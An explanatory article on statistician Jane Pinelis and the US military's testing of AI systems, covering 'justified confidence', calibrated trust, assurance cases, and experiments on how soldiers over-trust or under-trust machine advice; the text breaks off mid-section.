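# Jane Pinelis on justified confidence and calibrated trust in military AI

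## Jane Pinelis and the meaning of "justified confidence"

Jane Pinelis is a statistician who led the testing of artificial intelligence at two United States Defense Department organizations, Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and then became the department's first chief of AI assurance. AI assurance means gathering evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements and that people can use it responsibly. Pinelis thinks this work should give everyone who relies on an AI system "justified confidence" in it, meaning confidence based on evidence about how the system performs in stated conditions. She prefers that aim to the more common one of getting people to trust AI. The evidence will differ with the person and the use, and sometimes it will show that a system deserves little confidence.

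### Career

Pinelis earned a doctorate in statistics from the University of Michigan in 2009. According to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics biography *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, she specializes in the design of experiments and in causal inference, the study of when data support a claim about causes. At the Marine Corps's operational testing agency, she led the design and analysis of a widely publicized experiment on integrating women into combat units. She later managed a group at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organization that works for the Pentagon, and helped the Pentagon's operational test office bring statistical design into its tests.

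Pinelis then became the first director of test and evaluation for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. She ran the testing of models for computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and language processing, and her team used the results to advise Maven's leaders on fielding them. She also oversaw tests of how well people worked with the models. In January 2020 she became the first test chief of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's hub for AI projects, and in January 2022 its chief of AI assurance. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office absorbed the center that year. Pinelis kept the title and, according to her biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank, oversaw both the test directorate and the "responsible AI" directorate, which puts the department's ethical principles into practice.

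She has since moved to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does much of its work for the military. CSIS and CDA Institute's *Jane Pinelis* (2024) both list her as chief AI engineer in its Applied Information Sciences Branch. A directory listing, The Org's *Yevgeniya Pinelis*, is headed "Chief Scientist, Special Operations", but its text still calls her chief AI engineer, so she may have changed jobs within the laboratory.

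### How the military tests a system

Test and evaluation is the military's formal process for measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the Department of the Air Force (DAF) version in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). In developmental testing, engineers check components, then subsystems, then the integrated system against the technical specifications and the contract. In operational testing, representative users carry out realistic missions in conditions as close as possible to combat, and testers judge whether the system lets those users accomplish the mission.

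For aircraft, the Air Force has traditionally kept the two apart. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to the field with explicit warnings about the limits of its performance, and crews learn those limits in classrooms, simulators and flights. The committee observes that crews initially trust whatever the test community has cleared because of seventy years of experience.

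Learned models, whose behavior comes from training on data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, make both stages of this process harder. Developmental testing needs a specification. In her slides for the talk *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pinelis (2021) describes the tasks of military AI as "dynamic and poorly constrained", with success hard to define or measure. Even with a good specification, engineers lose some of their usual tools, including redundancy. If two components each fail once in a thousand uses, and they fail independently, both will fail at once only about once in a million. A representative of the chipmaker NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle safety team told the National Academies committee that this multiplication does not hold for a pair of neural networks. A single cause can make both fail, and nobody has a method for analyzing such common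 failures, so the combined failure rate is hard to determine.

Pinelis writes in her slides that operational testing can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalizing from the results is "difficult to impossible". Testers cannot try a radar in every condition either, but Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that efficient test design draws on what people already know about a kind of system. Her explanation appears in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the proceedings of a 2022 workshop on AI in the Army. For radars, that knowledge comes from eighty years of small changes, performance tests and operators' experience. AI has very little of that history, so testers have much less to go on when they choose which conditions to try and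 estimate how the system will perform in the rest.

Pinelis's slides also call for testing across the "cradle-to-grave" life of a system. The National Academies committee considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Developers then have to retrain the model and test it again on both the old and new conditions. But under the Air Force's process, the model by then belongs to an operational unit, which has neither the people nor the equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify it. The committee concluded that the existing process fails when applied to AI. The difficulty remained in September 2025, when War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, relayed a Defense Science Board warning that rapidly advancing technologies are the hardest problem testers face.

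### What Pinelis means by the phrase

If testers cannot give an AI system the blanket assurance they give an aircraft, they need another way to describe what a user is entitled to believe about it. Pinelis prefers "justified confidence" to "trust". In a 2022 interview with Mark Minevich for Forbes, she said that "trust" has too many meanings, while justified confidence is "something we can measure and calibrate".

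To measure a model's performance, testers might run it on desert imagery containing 100 vehicles. If it finds 90, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate on imagery of that kind is about 82 to 95 percent. A commander can compare that range with what the mission requires, and a larger test will narrow it. The result does not support using the model over jungle. Calibrating means bringing people's expectations into line with results like these. Researchers call the outcome calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do, so that people rely on it where it works and not where it fails.

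Measuring and calibrating are different tasks, though. A tester can compute the interval without involving users, but must run a separate experiment with users to find out whether their confidence matches it.

How much evidence makes confidence "justified" is also debatable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot be enough where the stakes demand very high confidence. They hold that the assurer must also thoroughly understand the system's internal design and operation, and that learned models are too opaque to allow this. By their standard, a long run of good test results could justify using a model for some purposes but not for the most dangerous ones.

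### Where the phrase came from

Pinelis did not coin "justified confidence". Defense engineers were using it by 2008, when the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group, published *Engineering for System Assurance*. The committee responsible for it had three chairs, two of them Pentagon officials. *System Assurance*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), preserves the NDIA's definition of system assurance as "justified confidence" that a system works as its makers intended and contains no weaknesses, planted or accidental, that an attacker could use. This security engineer's definition does not mention operators who trust a machine too much or too little.

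The phrase reached a wide audience in AI policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress. The commissioners warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of their March 2021 final report, that if AI systems routinely disappoint or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. They wrote that those in charge of a system must be able to answer "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence". They took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Under the standard, the more heavily people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds need to be.

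The standard is of limited help to a tester. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines terms such as "claim", "argument" and "evidence" but does not explain how to measure or demonstrate any particular property. Pinelis calls justified confidence measurable, but testers have to supply the methods for measuring it.

Her own offices changed their vocabulary over about two years. In May 2020 the JAIC described the goal of its test team as ensuring that warfighters "can trust the operational systems", and Pinelis's slides of October 2021 still used the phrase "responsible, trusted AI". By August 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the formula "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence", which appears in its test chief's slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022). Elliott gives the goal of AI assurance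 as providing that confidence to "stakeholders", from warfighters and commanders to taxpayers and allies. This is the office's language, not hers, but the two overlap a good deal. Pinelis had called test and evaluation "an opportunity for asymmetric advantage", and Elliott used the same words about AI assurance.

Pinelis credits British colleagues with defining "AI assurance", and two other sources are consistent with her account. Her 2021 slides name Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, as one of the partners on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for its use. She also discussed AI assurance on the TechSequences podcast episode *Building Trust in AI Systems* (2023), and TechSequences' reading list for the episode includes a Dstl guide to the assurance of AI and autonomous systems.

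### Trustworthiness, confidence and reliance

The clearest definitions came from David Tate of IDA, where Pinelis had once led the test science team. In April 2021, a month after the commission's report, Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, objected to speaking of trust in AI "as if it were a single thing". He proposed calling a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

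1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

Under the third condition, a system's trustworthiness depends partly on human behavior. Tate's example is a self-driving car whose driver sits idle for hours and then must suddenly take decisive action. Such a car cannot be trustworthy, however good its software, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the same kind of system raised costs without improving detection. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This should worry military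 testers too, because users in an operational test generally know the system is being tested.

Tate calls a system "assured" once the officials who regulate its use have "sufficient justified confidence" in its trustworthiness to permit that use in particular contexts. Assurance therefore depends on whose confidence is needed, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence supports in that context. For Tate, the purpose of testing is to produce the evidence that an assurance case needs. A system can be trustworthy but not assured, because nobody has yet shown that it is trustworthy. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear.

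Confidence can also exceed what the evidence supports, or rest on something other than evidence. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may reasonably have reassured the public, but a regulator could learn nothing from it about the aircraft.

Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as accepting its output, checking it or switching it off. Tate takes up a 2020 paper by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, who wanted military testing to "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to give it a task. He answers that the commander needs assurance, while the operator has a different need, to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on interface design, training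 and familiarity as well as test results. He also rejects the popular advice to "build trust in" to AI, because an operator's trust changes with experience and no design choice can settle it in advance. Pinelis made a related point at a CSET event while she was test chief at the JAIC. She said her colleagues were often designing tools to help humans, but "it's important as well to consider how the humans might behave".

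Tate and Pinelis differ over who should have the confidence. Tate's definition of "assured" concerns the authorities who permit a system's use, whereas Pinelis wants the operator to have justified confidence as well. The National Academies committee tried to combine the two views by recommending that the Air Force adopt Tate's framework and describing justified confidence as something that users build continuously and never finish building. Its account lost some of Tate's precision. At one point the committee explains the term as how well a system can be expected to justify its own decisions, which is a feature of the machine and not anyone's confidence in it. The committee also expects that continued good performance on low-risk tasks will give users more confidence when the risks are higher. This is a plausible prediction about people, but Tate asks for evidence that fits the context, and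 a model's good record at sorting supply orders is very weak evidence of how well it will pick out targets.

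## How testing, training and documentation are meant to justify confidence

Pinelis starts from the people who rely on a system, because they rely on it for different things. Pieced together from her talks and interviews, her method has four steps:

1. Name the person who must rely on the system.
2. State the claim about the system that this person needs supported.
3. Gather evidence for that claim.
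4. Report where the evidence runs out.

### Different people, different evidence

Pinelis gives three examples. A warfighter needs to know the conditions in which the system fails, including whether it works in the dark. A buyer needs to know what the system is worth. An ally needs assurance that it will be used ethically.

One test score cannot serve everyone who relies on it. Suppose a model that looks for vehicles in drone video finds 95 percent of them by day and 60 percent by night, and nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test footage appear by day. Its overall score is about 92 percent, which would mislead a crew about to fly at night. A buyer also needs to know how well analysts do without the model, because if they already find 90 percent of the vehicles, it may not be worth its price. To find out, testers could randomly assign some analysts to work with the model and others to work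 without it, then compare what the two groups find.

Ethical requirements are the hardest to put into numbers. In August 2020 Pinelis told a government technology conference that they are "very qualitative" and that testers have to translate them into something quantifiable for each product, according to Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team*. The Pentagon wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means partly that people can switch a system off when it misbehaves, so testers can time how long operators take to do it. "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and it is much less clear what testers should measure for that.

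Pinelis does not expect any system to pass every test. She told a Defense Department symposium that no system will ever be perfect, but that whatever warfighters receive must be "an asset and not a liability" (GovCIO Media, *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, 2022). A detector that fails at night can still be an asset, but it can become a liability if its crew doesn't know about the failure.

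The National Academies committee also thinks that what justifies confidence depends on the audience. Testers set conditions for releasing a system. Users care less about results from controlled settings than about how the system performs in operations and what happens when it fails. Officials deciding whether to approve an AI-enabled weapon want to know how it could fail and what the consequences would be.

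### Four kinds of test

Pinelis described four "pillars" of military AI testing at a workshop in June 2021. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* paraphrases her remarks, and her slides from October 2021 give much of the detail. The frameworks in the slides are her office's work as well as her own.

Testers run the algorithm on held-back data, which its developers have not seen. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples and lets testers compare vendors fairly. For a logistics project in 2020, the JAIC bought its first "test harness", software that runs vendors' models on representative data and measures their accuracy. Pinelis said vendors could submit a model, see how it did and quickly improve it.

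That speed is useful, but repeated tests on the same data can make the results less reliable. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true detection rate of 90 percent for vehicles, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set of 100 vehicles, the best of the 20 will score about 95 on average, by luck alone. Testers therefore need fresh data for the final measurement. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) reached a similar conclusion from experience. In its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, it tells testers that they will almost certainly divide their data badly the first time and should save some for later.

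Even a good result on new data is evidence only of how the algorithm itself performs on data of that kind. It is not evidence that the algorithm will work inside an aircraft.

**System integration.** Testers put the model into the larger system and check five properties that Pinelis lists: functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. Reliability means the probability that the system performs correctly for a specified length of time. An integration test might reveal that a model accurate on sharp images does badly on video compressed by the drone's radio link. Even a system that passes all five checks can present its results in a way that its users misread.

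Testers next study **human-system integration**, or how the people and the system work together. The office's framework follows the military's "observe, orient, decide, act" account of how people make decisions. Users have to understand the situation, make good decisions about "where and how to use this system", and get it to do what they intend. The framework's list of things to examine includes workload, inattention, over-trust, under-trust and "off-label" use, meaning use for a purpose the makers did not plan. It also includes "boundary awareness" and "envelope understanding", which bear on Pinelis's example of the warfighter and the dark. Such a test can support a claim that certain users, with certain preparation, know when to set the machine's advice aside. The result may not hold for users who are less experienced, more tired or under fire.

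Operational testing puts a system through a realistic mission, which for the CDAO includes a realistic adversary. It gives the most direct evidence on whether the system helps a unit do its job, but it is expensive, so testers get few trials. The framework in Pinelis's slides therefore includes "tactical testing", smaller and more frequent tests that build up to the formal operational test, each putting stress on one aspect of the mission.

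The same framework treats decisions as part of performance and sorts them into perceptual ("What?"), procedural ("How?") and executive (setting goals). A tester can mark a perceptual decision right or wrong, for example by checking whether an object labeled as a truck was one. Several routes to a target may all be reasonable, so a system that plans routes needs a different kind of scoring. Nobody can test for everything, so under the framework failures should also be "graceful". For example, a detector that warns its operator that the picture is too dark fails more gracefully than one that labels a bus as a tank.

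### Choosing the conditions

In all four kinds of test, testers have to choose which conditions to try. At the workshop Pinelis recommended design of experiments, her own specialty, in which testers vary several conditions together according to a plan. Testers of the vehicle detector, for example, could fly by day or night, over desert or forest, at high or low altitude, and in clear air or haze, which makes 16 combinations. If they just fly when they can, most of the night flights may happen to be over forest, and nobody will know whether darkness or trees caused the misses. Under a balanced plan, they fly equally often by day and by night over each terrain, at each altitude and in each kind of air, so they can separate the effect of darkness from the effects of the other conditions.

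Testers can estimate the effect of each condition from a well-chosen half of the 16 combinations if they can assume that no three conditions interact. But with only those eight combinations, they cannot distinguish problems caused by combining darkness with forest from problems caused by combining altitude with haze. Radar testers can often rule out one explanation from long experience. Testers of learned models have little such experience, the difficulty that Heather Frase described, so testing only half the combinations is riskier for them.

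Pinelis also recommended survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails. It lets testers use incomplete observations. If a flight ends after ten hours without a failure, they know only that a failure would have taken more than ten hours.

### What 300 successes show

Suppose the detector goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have a 99 percent chance of success in each trial, so the probability of 300 straight successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and any higher failure rate would make it lower. Testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent. To show a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

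Three hundred frames from one drone flight share the same light, terrain and camera, so they are not independent and may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. If 270 of the trials were run by day and 30 by night, the night trials alone show only that the failure rate in the dark is below about 9.5 percent. If all 300 were run by day, the warfighter who asked about the dark has no answer. A 1 percent failure rate reflects how often the bad conditions turned up in the test, and an enemy who discovers those conditions can produce them on purpose, making failures more frequent.

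Retraining can also change how a model behaves. If a model passed 300 trials before it was retrained, that result applies to the new version only as far as testers can argue that the two behave alike. The Pentagon's operational test office recommended to the National Academies committee that systems performing mission- or safety-critical tasks undergo an operational test before each substantive update is fielded. The committee agreed and suggested running many of these tests in realistic simulations. It expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed.

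### Arguments as well as scores

Tests cover only a fraction of the conditions that matter, so a score alone cannot support a claim about the untested ones. Pinelis therefore wants formal reasoning and qualitative argument alongside the scores. Her slides list assurance cases among the frameworks for testers.

An assurance case for the detector might begin with the claim that a trained crew can rely on it over desert in daylight. Test scores support part of this claim, but an assurer also needs a reasoned comparison of terrain, vehicles and cameras to show that the test desert resembles the one where the crew will fly. The case might also include the claim that the system always displays a warning when the light falls below a set level. The warning code is short and simple, so engineers may be able to prove that it works for every light reading, which no number of trials could do. The proof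 doesn't show how accurate the detector is, but a reliable warning helps keep people from using it in conditions where nobody has tested it.

Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer see its weakest step and object to it, for example if the comparison of deserts rests on one engineer's impression. But it does not supply a missing reason. Bloomfield and Rushby consider learned models too opaque for the most dangerous uses. They could accept every other step of this case and still reject the inference from tested conditions to untested ones.

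### Training and documentation

The claim in this example is about a trained crew, so the evidence has to cover training. Pinelis's slides list "training", along with tactics and concepts of operation, as things to examine in human-system integration. If crews in the operational test spent two days learning where the detector fails, but crews in the field get a 20-minute briefing, the test results no longer support the claim, even though the software is identical. The same thing happens when a unit shortens its course or an experienced crew rotates out.

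An assurer therefore needs evidence beyond attendance records that the training works. The assurer could show trained operators new scenes, ask them to predict where the detector will fail, and compare their predictions with what it does. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether training changes how much people rely on machines. The Defense Department (DoD) wants programs to look into such matters early. In the foreword to DoD's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the department's director of developmental testing names calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical to avoid "costly rework".

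Documentation has to record the limits of the tests for people who were not there. "99 percent reliable" is a poor summary of the 300 trials because a user needs to know which version testers ran, in what conditions, with what kind of crew, and which conditions nobody tried. The pilot's documentation may have to fit on a card, with "untested at night" near the top. Panelists at the NIST workshop generally agreed that developers should also document the constraints and limitations of their data sets.

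Pinelis's 2021 slides mention documentation only briefly, as one of the services the Pentagon could buy under a shared testing contract. CDAO later gave it more attention. The 2024 slides define model testing as "evaluating and documenting" models and data, and describe a tool that turns test results into standard PowerPoint reports. CDAO's resource page also prompts organizations to ask how they document and communicate evaluation results. These measures mostly help testers and program managers, because a PowerPoint report reaches the crew only if someone rewrites it for them.

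Some of the most useful information for a crew can come from the running system, because many models attach a probability to each detection. Elliott's 2022 slides list "confidence calibration testing" among the office's tools. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the detections it marks "80 percent" are correct, so an operator can use the number to decide which detections to check. Calibration can fail in new conditions, so the number needs the same written limits as any other test result.

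### What the Pentagon's AI office built

In February 2024 the CDAO was still using the mission statement from Pinelis's time there, with the same list of stakeholders. In it the office promised "justified confidence" that the department's AI would meet its requirements and serve the mission ethically. The office now had a separate framework for each of the four kinds of test that she had described in 2021, and it released all four publicly in May. CDAO (2024) announced them as "aimed at building trust", though Pinelis had tried to replace the word "trust".

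The office wrote the frameworks for testers without expertise in AI. It hoped to get them to "an ~80-90% solution" and planned more detailed guidebooks for particular uses. This aim is sensible for routine systems, since the department has far more testers than AI specialists. But the remaining 10 to 20 percent may well include the rare failures that matter most in a weapon.

Its shared tools come from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of software libraries that any program can use. One tool alters images to imitate realistic changes in the sensor or the scene. Others attack a model with inputs designed to deceive it, check the test data for wrong labels, or highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. With tools like these, a program can test a model under many more conditions than it could afford to test in flight.

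JATIC covers only the testing of models, and it began with models that classify images and detect objects in them. The office explained that tools for testing models work across many missions, while later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular mission. It also admitted that testers lacked tools for operationally realistic conditions. The Pentagon has therefore built its best shared tools for testing models on held-back data, which is the kind of test furthest from the warfighter's question.

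The tools need checking as well. At the 2021 workshop, Chuck Howell of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, said that aviation engineers have to show that their testing tools are fit for use. He said that tools meant to explain why a model gave a particular answer often fail such scrutiny. If unreliable highlighting on an image persuades a commander that the model is using the right part of the image, the commander becomes more confident without good evidence.

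The CDAO also lists, as a lesson from helping programs, that AI makes it harder to answer "how much test is enough?" Part of the reason is that 300 trials without a failure become 4,800 if the 1 percent limit on the failure rate must be shown separately for each of the 16 combinations of light, terrain, altitude and air. A substantially retrained model might need them all again. Elliott adds in slides that incoming data drifts away from what the model learned and that adversaries adapt to its weaknesses, so the office began studying how to monitor systems in the field.

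Statistics alone cannot justify confidence in a system, because someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the National Academies committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were not sufficient for AI and that it did not yet have equivalents. One of the office's main aims was to prevent "intolerable outcomes", which somebody would have to define for each system. The committee found in 2023 that the office had issued no formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI. DoD (2024) filled that gap with a manual that took effect in December and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

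## Too much trust and too little: her argument and the studies of military users

Even when officials have set an acceptable risk and testers have shown that a system stays within it, users can still over-trust the system, relying on it more than its performance warrants, or under-trust it, relying on it less. Pinelis's approach works only if good evidence and training help people avoid both errors. Researchers have begun to study how military users behave.

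### Pinelis on the two errors

The slides Pinelis presented in 2021 include a human-system testing framework that pairs "Over-trust" with "Misuse" and "Under-trust" with "Disuse". Psychologists have long used "misuse" and "disuse" to mean relying on automation too much and too little. The framework also lists complacency and the difference between a user's "perceived" and "actual" awareness of the situation. The slides do not rank one error above the other.

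She was more direct about systems that nobody trusts, saying in her 2022 Forbes interview that the Defense Department will not use a system that is untested and untrusted. Refusing an untested system is not necessarily under-trust, though, because nobody yet knows how much reliance it deserves. The department may be losing a useful system or avoiding an accident, and testing lets officials find out which.

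Her account of justified confidence implies a warning against over-trust, since a crew that relies on a detector at night because it did well by day has gone beyond its evidence. Her related remark that designers should consider how humans might behave covers much more than misplaced trust. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, she added that people should behave "in a way that's consistent with ethical principles".

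### What each error costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector is right 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent by night. Its operator, working alone, is right 80 percent of the time, day or night. The cases are split evenly between day and night.

| How the operator uses the detector | Right by day | Right by night | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts it | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
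| Never uses it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts it in a random half of cases | 87.5% | 70% | 78.75% |
| Uses it only by day | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

In 1,000 cases, the operator who uses the detector only by day makes 125 mistakes. Always accepting the detector's answer adds 100 mistakes, all at night, and never using it adds 75, all by day. An official who saw only the overall accuracy, 77.5 percent for the detector and 80 percent for the operator alone, would probably reject a detector that could prevent more than a third of the operator's mistakes.

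The third row shows that calibrated trust differs from moderate trust. An operator who accepts half of the detector's answers regardless of the light does worse than one who never switches the detector on.

Which error does more harm depends on the mission. If fewer than about 43 percent of the cases came at night, always accepting the detector would produce fewer mistakes than never using it. The example also treats every mistake as equally bad, although striking a bus is usually worse than missing a truck.

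### Whether soldiers follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a bad recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

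Their own experiment tests for both tendencies. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers described as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

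The main analysis uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, including those in which it was right. The experiment could not detect the other kind of automation bias, failing to act when the machine raises no alarm.

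Cadets were about as averse to algorithms as the public. By the paper's count, they rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. But these figures probably exaggerate the aversion. Participants counted as following advice only if they switched to it, and those whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The researchers say they analyzed advice that contradicted the first answer, but the paper counts 516 rounds, nearly the total expected for algorithmic advice of any kind. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm in 44 percent of them, that total would be about 519. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed.

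Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using intelligence from either the AI system or human officers. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

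Approving fewer strikes when the intelligence comes from an AI rather than from officers is under-trust only if the AI's intelligence is as reliable as the officers'. Soldiers may be right to hesitate to kill many civilians based on an AI's intelligence.

Other researchers have found more deference to AI. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) treats over-trust as people's normal starting point and draws on its own experiments with grave decisions. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* relays a +972 Magazine report that the Israeli military used AI to select more than 30,000 targets in Gaza with minimal human input, and that personnel ignored a 10 percent false positive rate. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of the early reporting. They think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. They also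 think the military's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

If they are right, the experiments and the reports may both be accurate. A soldier who is wary of AI can still approve its targets if a certain score is good enough under the rules. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training operators would do little to correct that error, because their superiors made it. Volume may matter too, because an officer with many more recommendations to review has much less time to question each one. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day.

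### What training and test results change

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), attributes the cadets' results to training. The experiment compared cadets with the public but did not train either group, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets came from one country, while the public came from nine. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public, and more of the cadets studied science or engineering. The public also took the test three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI tools.

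The cadets' greater skill at the task is a more serious problem. In the practice rounds they got 77 percent of the answers right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can see the answer for themselves have much less reason to take advice than people who are guessing. The cadets still followed less bad advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In the same analysis, participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed bad advice, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

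To isolate the effect of training, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to take a course before the test and others to take it afterwards. Even a good result might not apply to the rest of the military. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment does isolate the effect of what people hear about testing, which also matters to Pinelis. The researchers randomly described each adviser, human or algorithm, either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

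The cadets paid attention to information about testing, as Pinelis would want, and relied more on the adviser because it was described as well-tested. But they could not check that claim, and the adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had randomized whether its advice was right. An exaggerated claim about testing might have the same effect in the field.

### Explanations can raise or lower trust

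Showing users the basis for a recommendation might help them judge it for themselves. The Israeli experiments tested this as well, and the gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which Bruce Schneier reprinted in his security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice.

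Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology reported the opposite effect at the National Academies workshop in 2022. She and her colleagues left the AI and its suggestions unchanged but showed users more of the information the AI had about the world when it made a suggestion. As users understood more of this information, they trusted the AI's abilities less, got better at noticing its mistakes, and did better on the task overall.

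These results can both be true, because users may trust a machine more when they see that it has good sources and less when they see that it is missing something important. But the Israeli finding about approvals cannot show whether the explanations improved anyone's judgment, since an explanation that made soldiers approve both good and bad recommendations more often would also close the gap. Feigh's study is more useful to a tester because it checked whether people could tell when the machine was wrong. It also shows the danger of judging an explanation by how much people trust the system afterwards, since anyone trying to "build trust" would have considered the better display in her experiment a failure.

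### When performance changes during a mission

Users also need to adjust when a system that has been working well starts to fail. Sandro Scielzo and Hely Lin of CAE, a company that makes military training systems, studied this in an F-16 simulator for their paper *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025). They had 28 people fly missions against enemy air defenses with four simulated uncrewed aircraft. Half were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

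The uncrewed aircraft combined their sensor readings into a score from 0 to 100 for each possible target. Under the rules, participants were to treat any target scoring above 80 as real and attack it, but in some missions the score was misleading and they could waste an attack on a decoy. They could check the readings of the individual aircraft before deciding, and afterwards they learned whether they had been right.

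Each participant flew four missions with up to five recommendations in each. In one mission all the advice was good, and in another it was all bad. In a third, the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, and the fourth reversed this order. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice.

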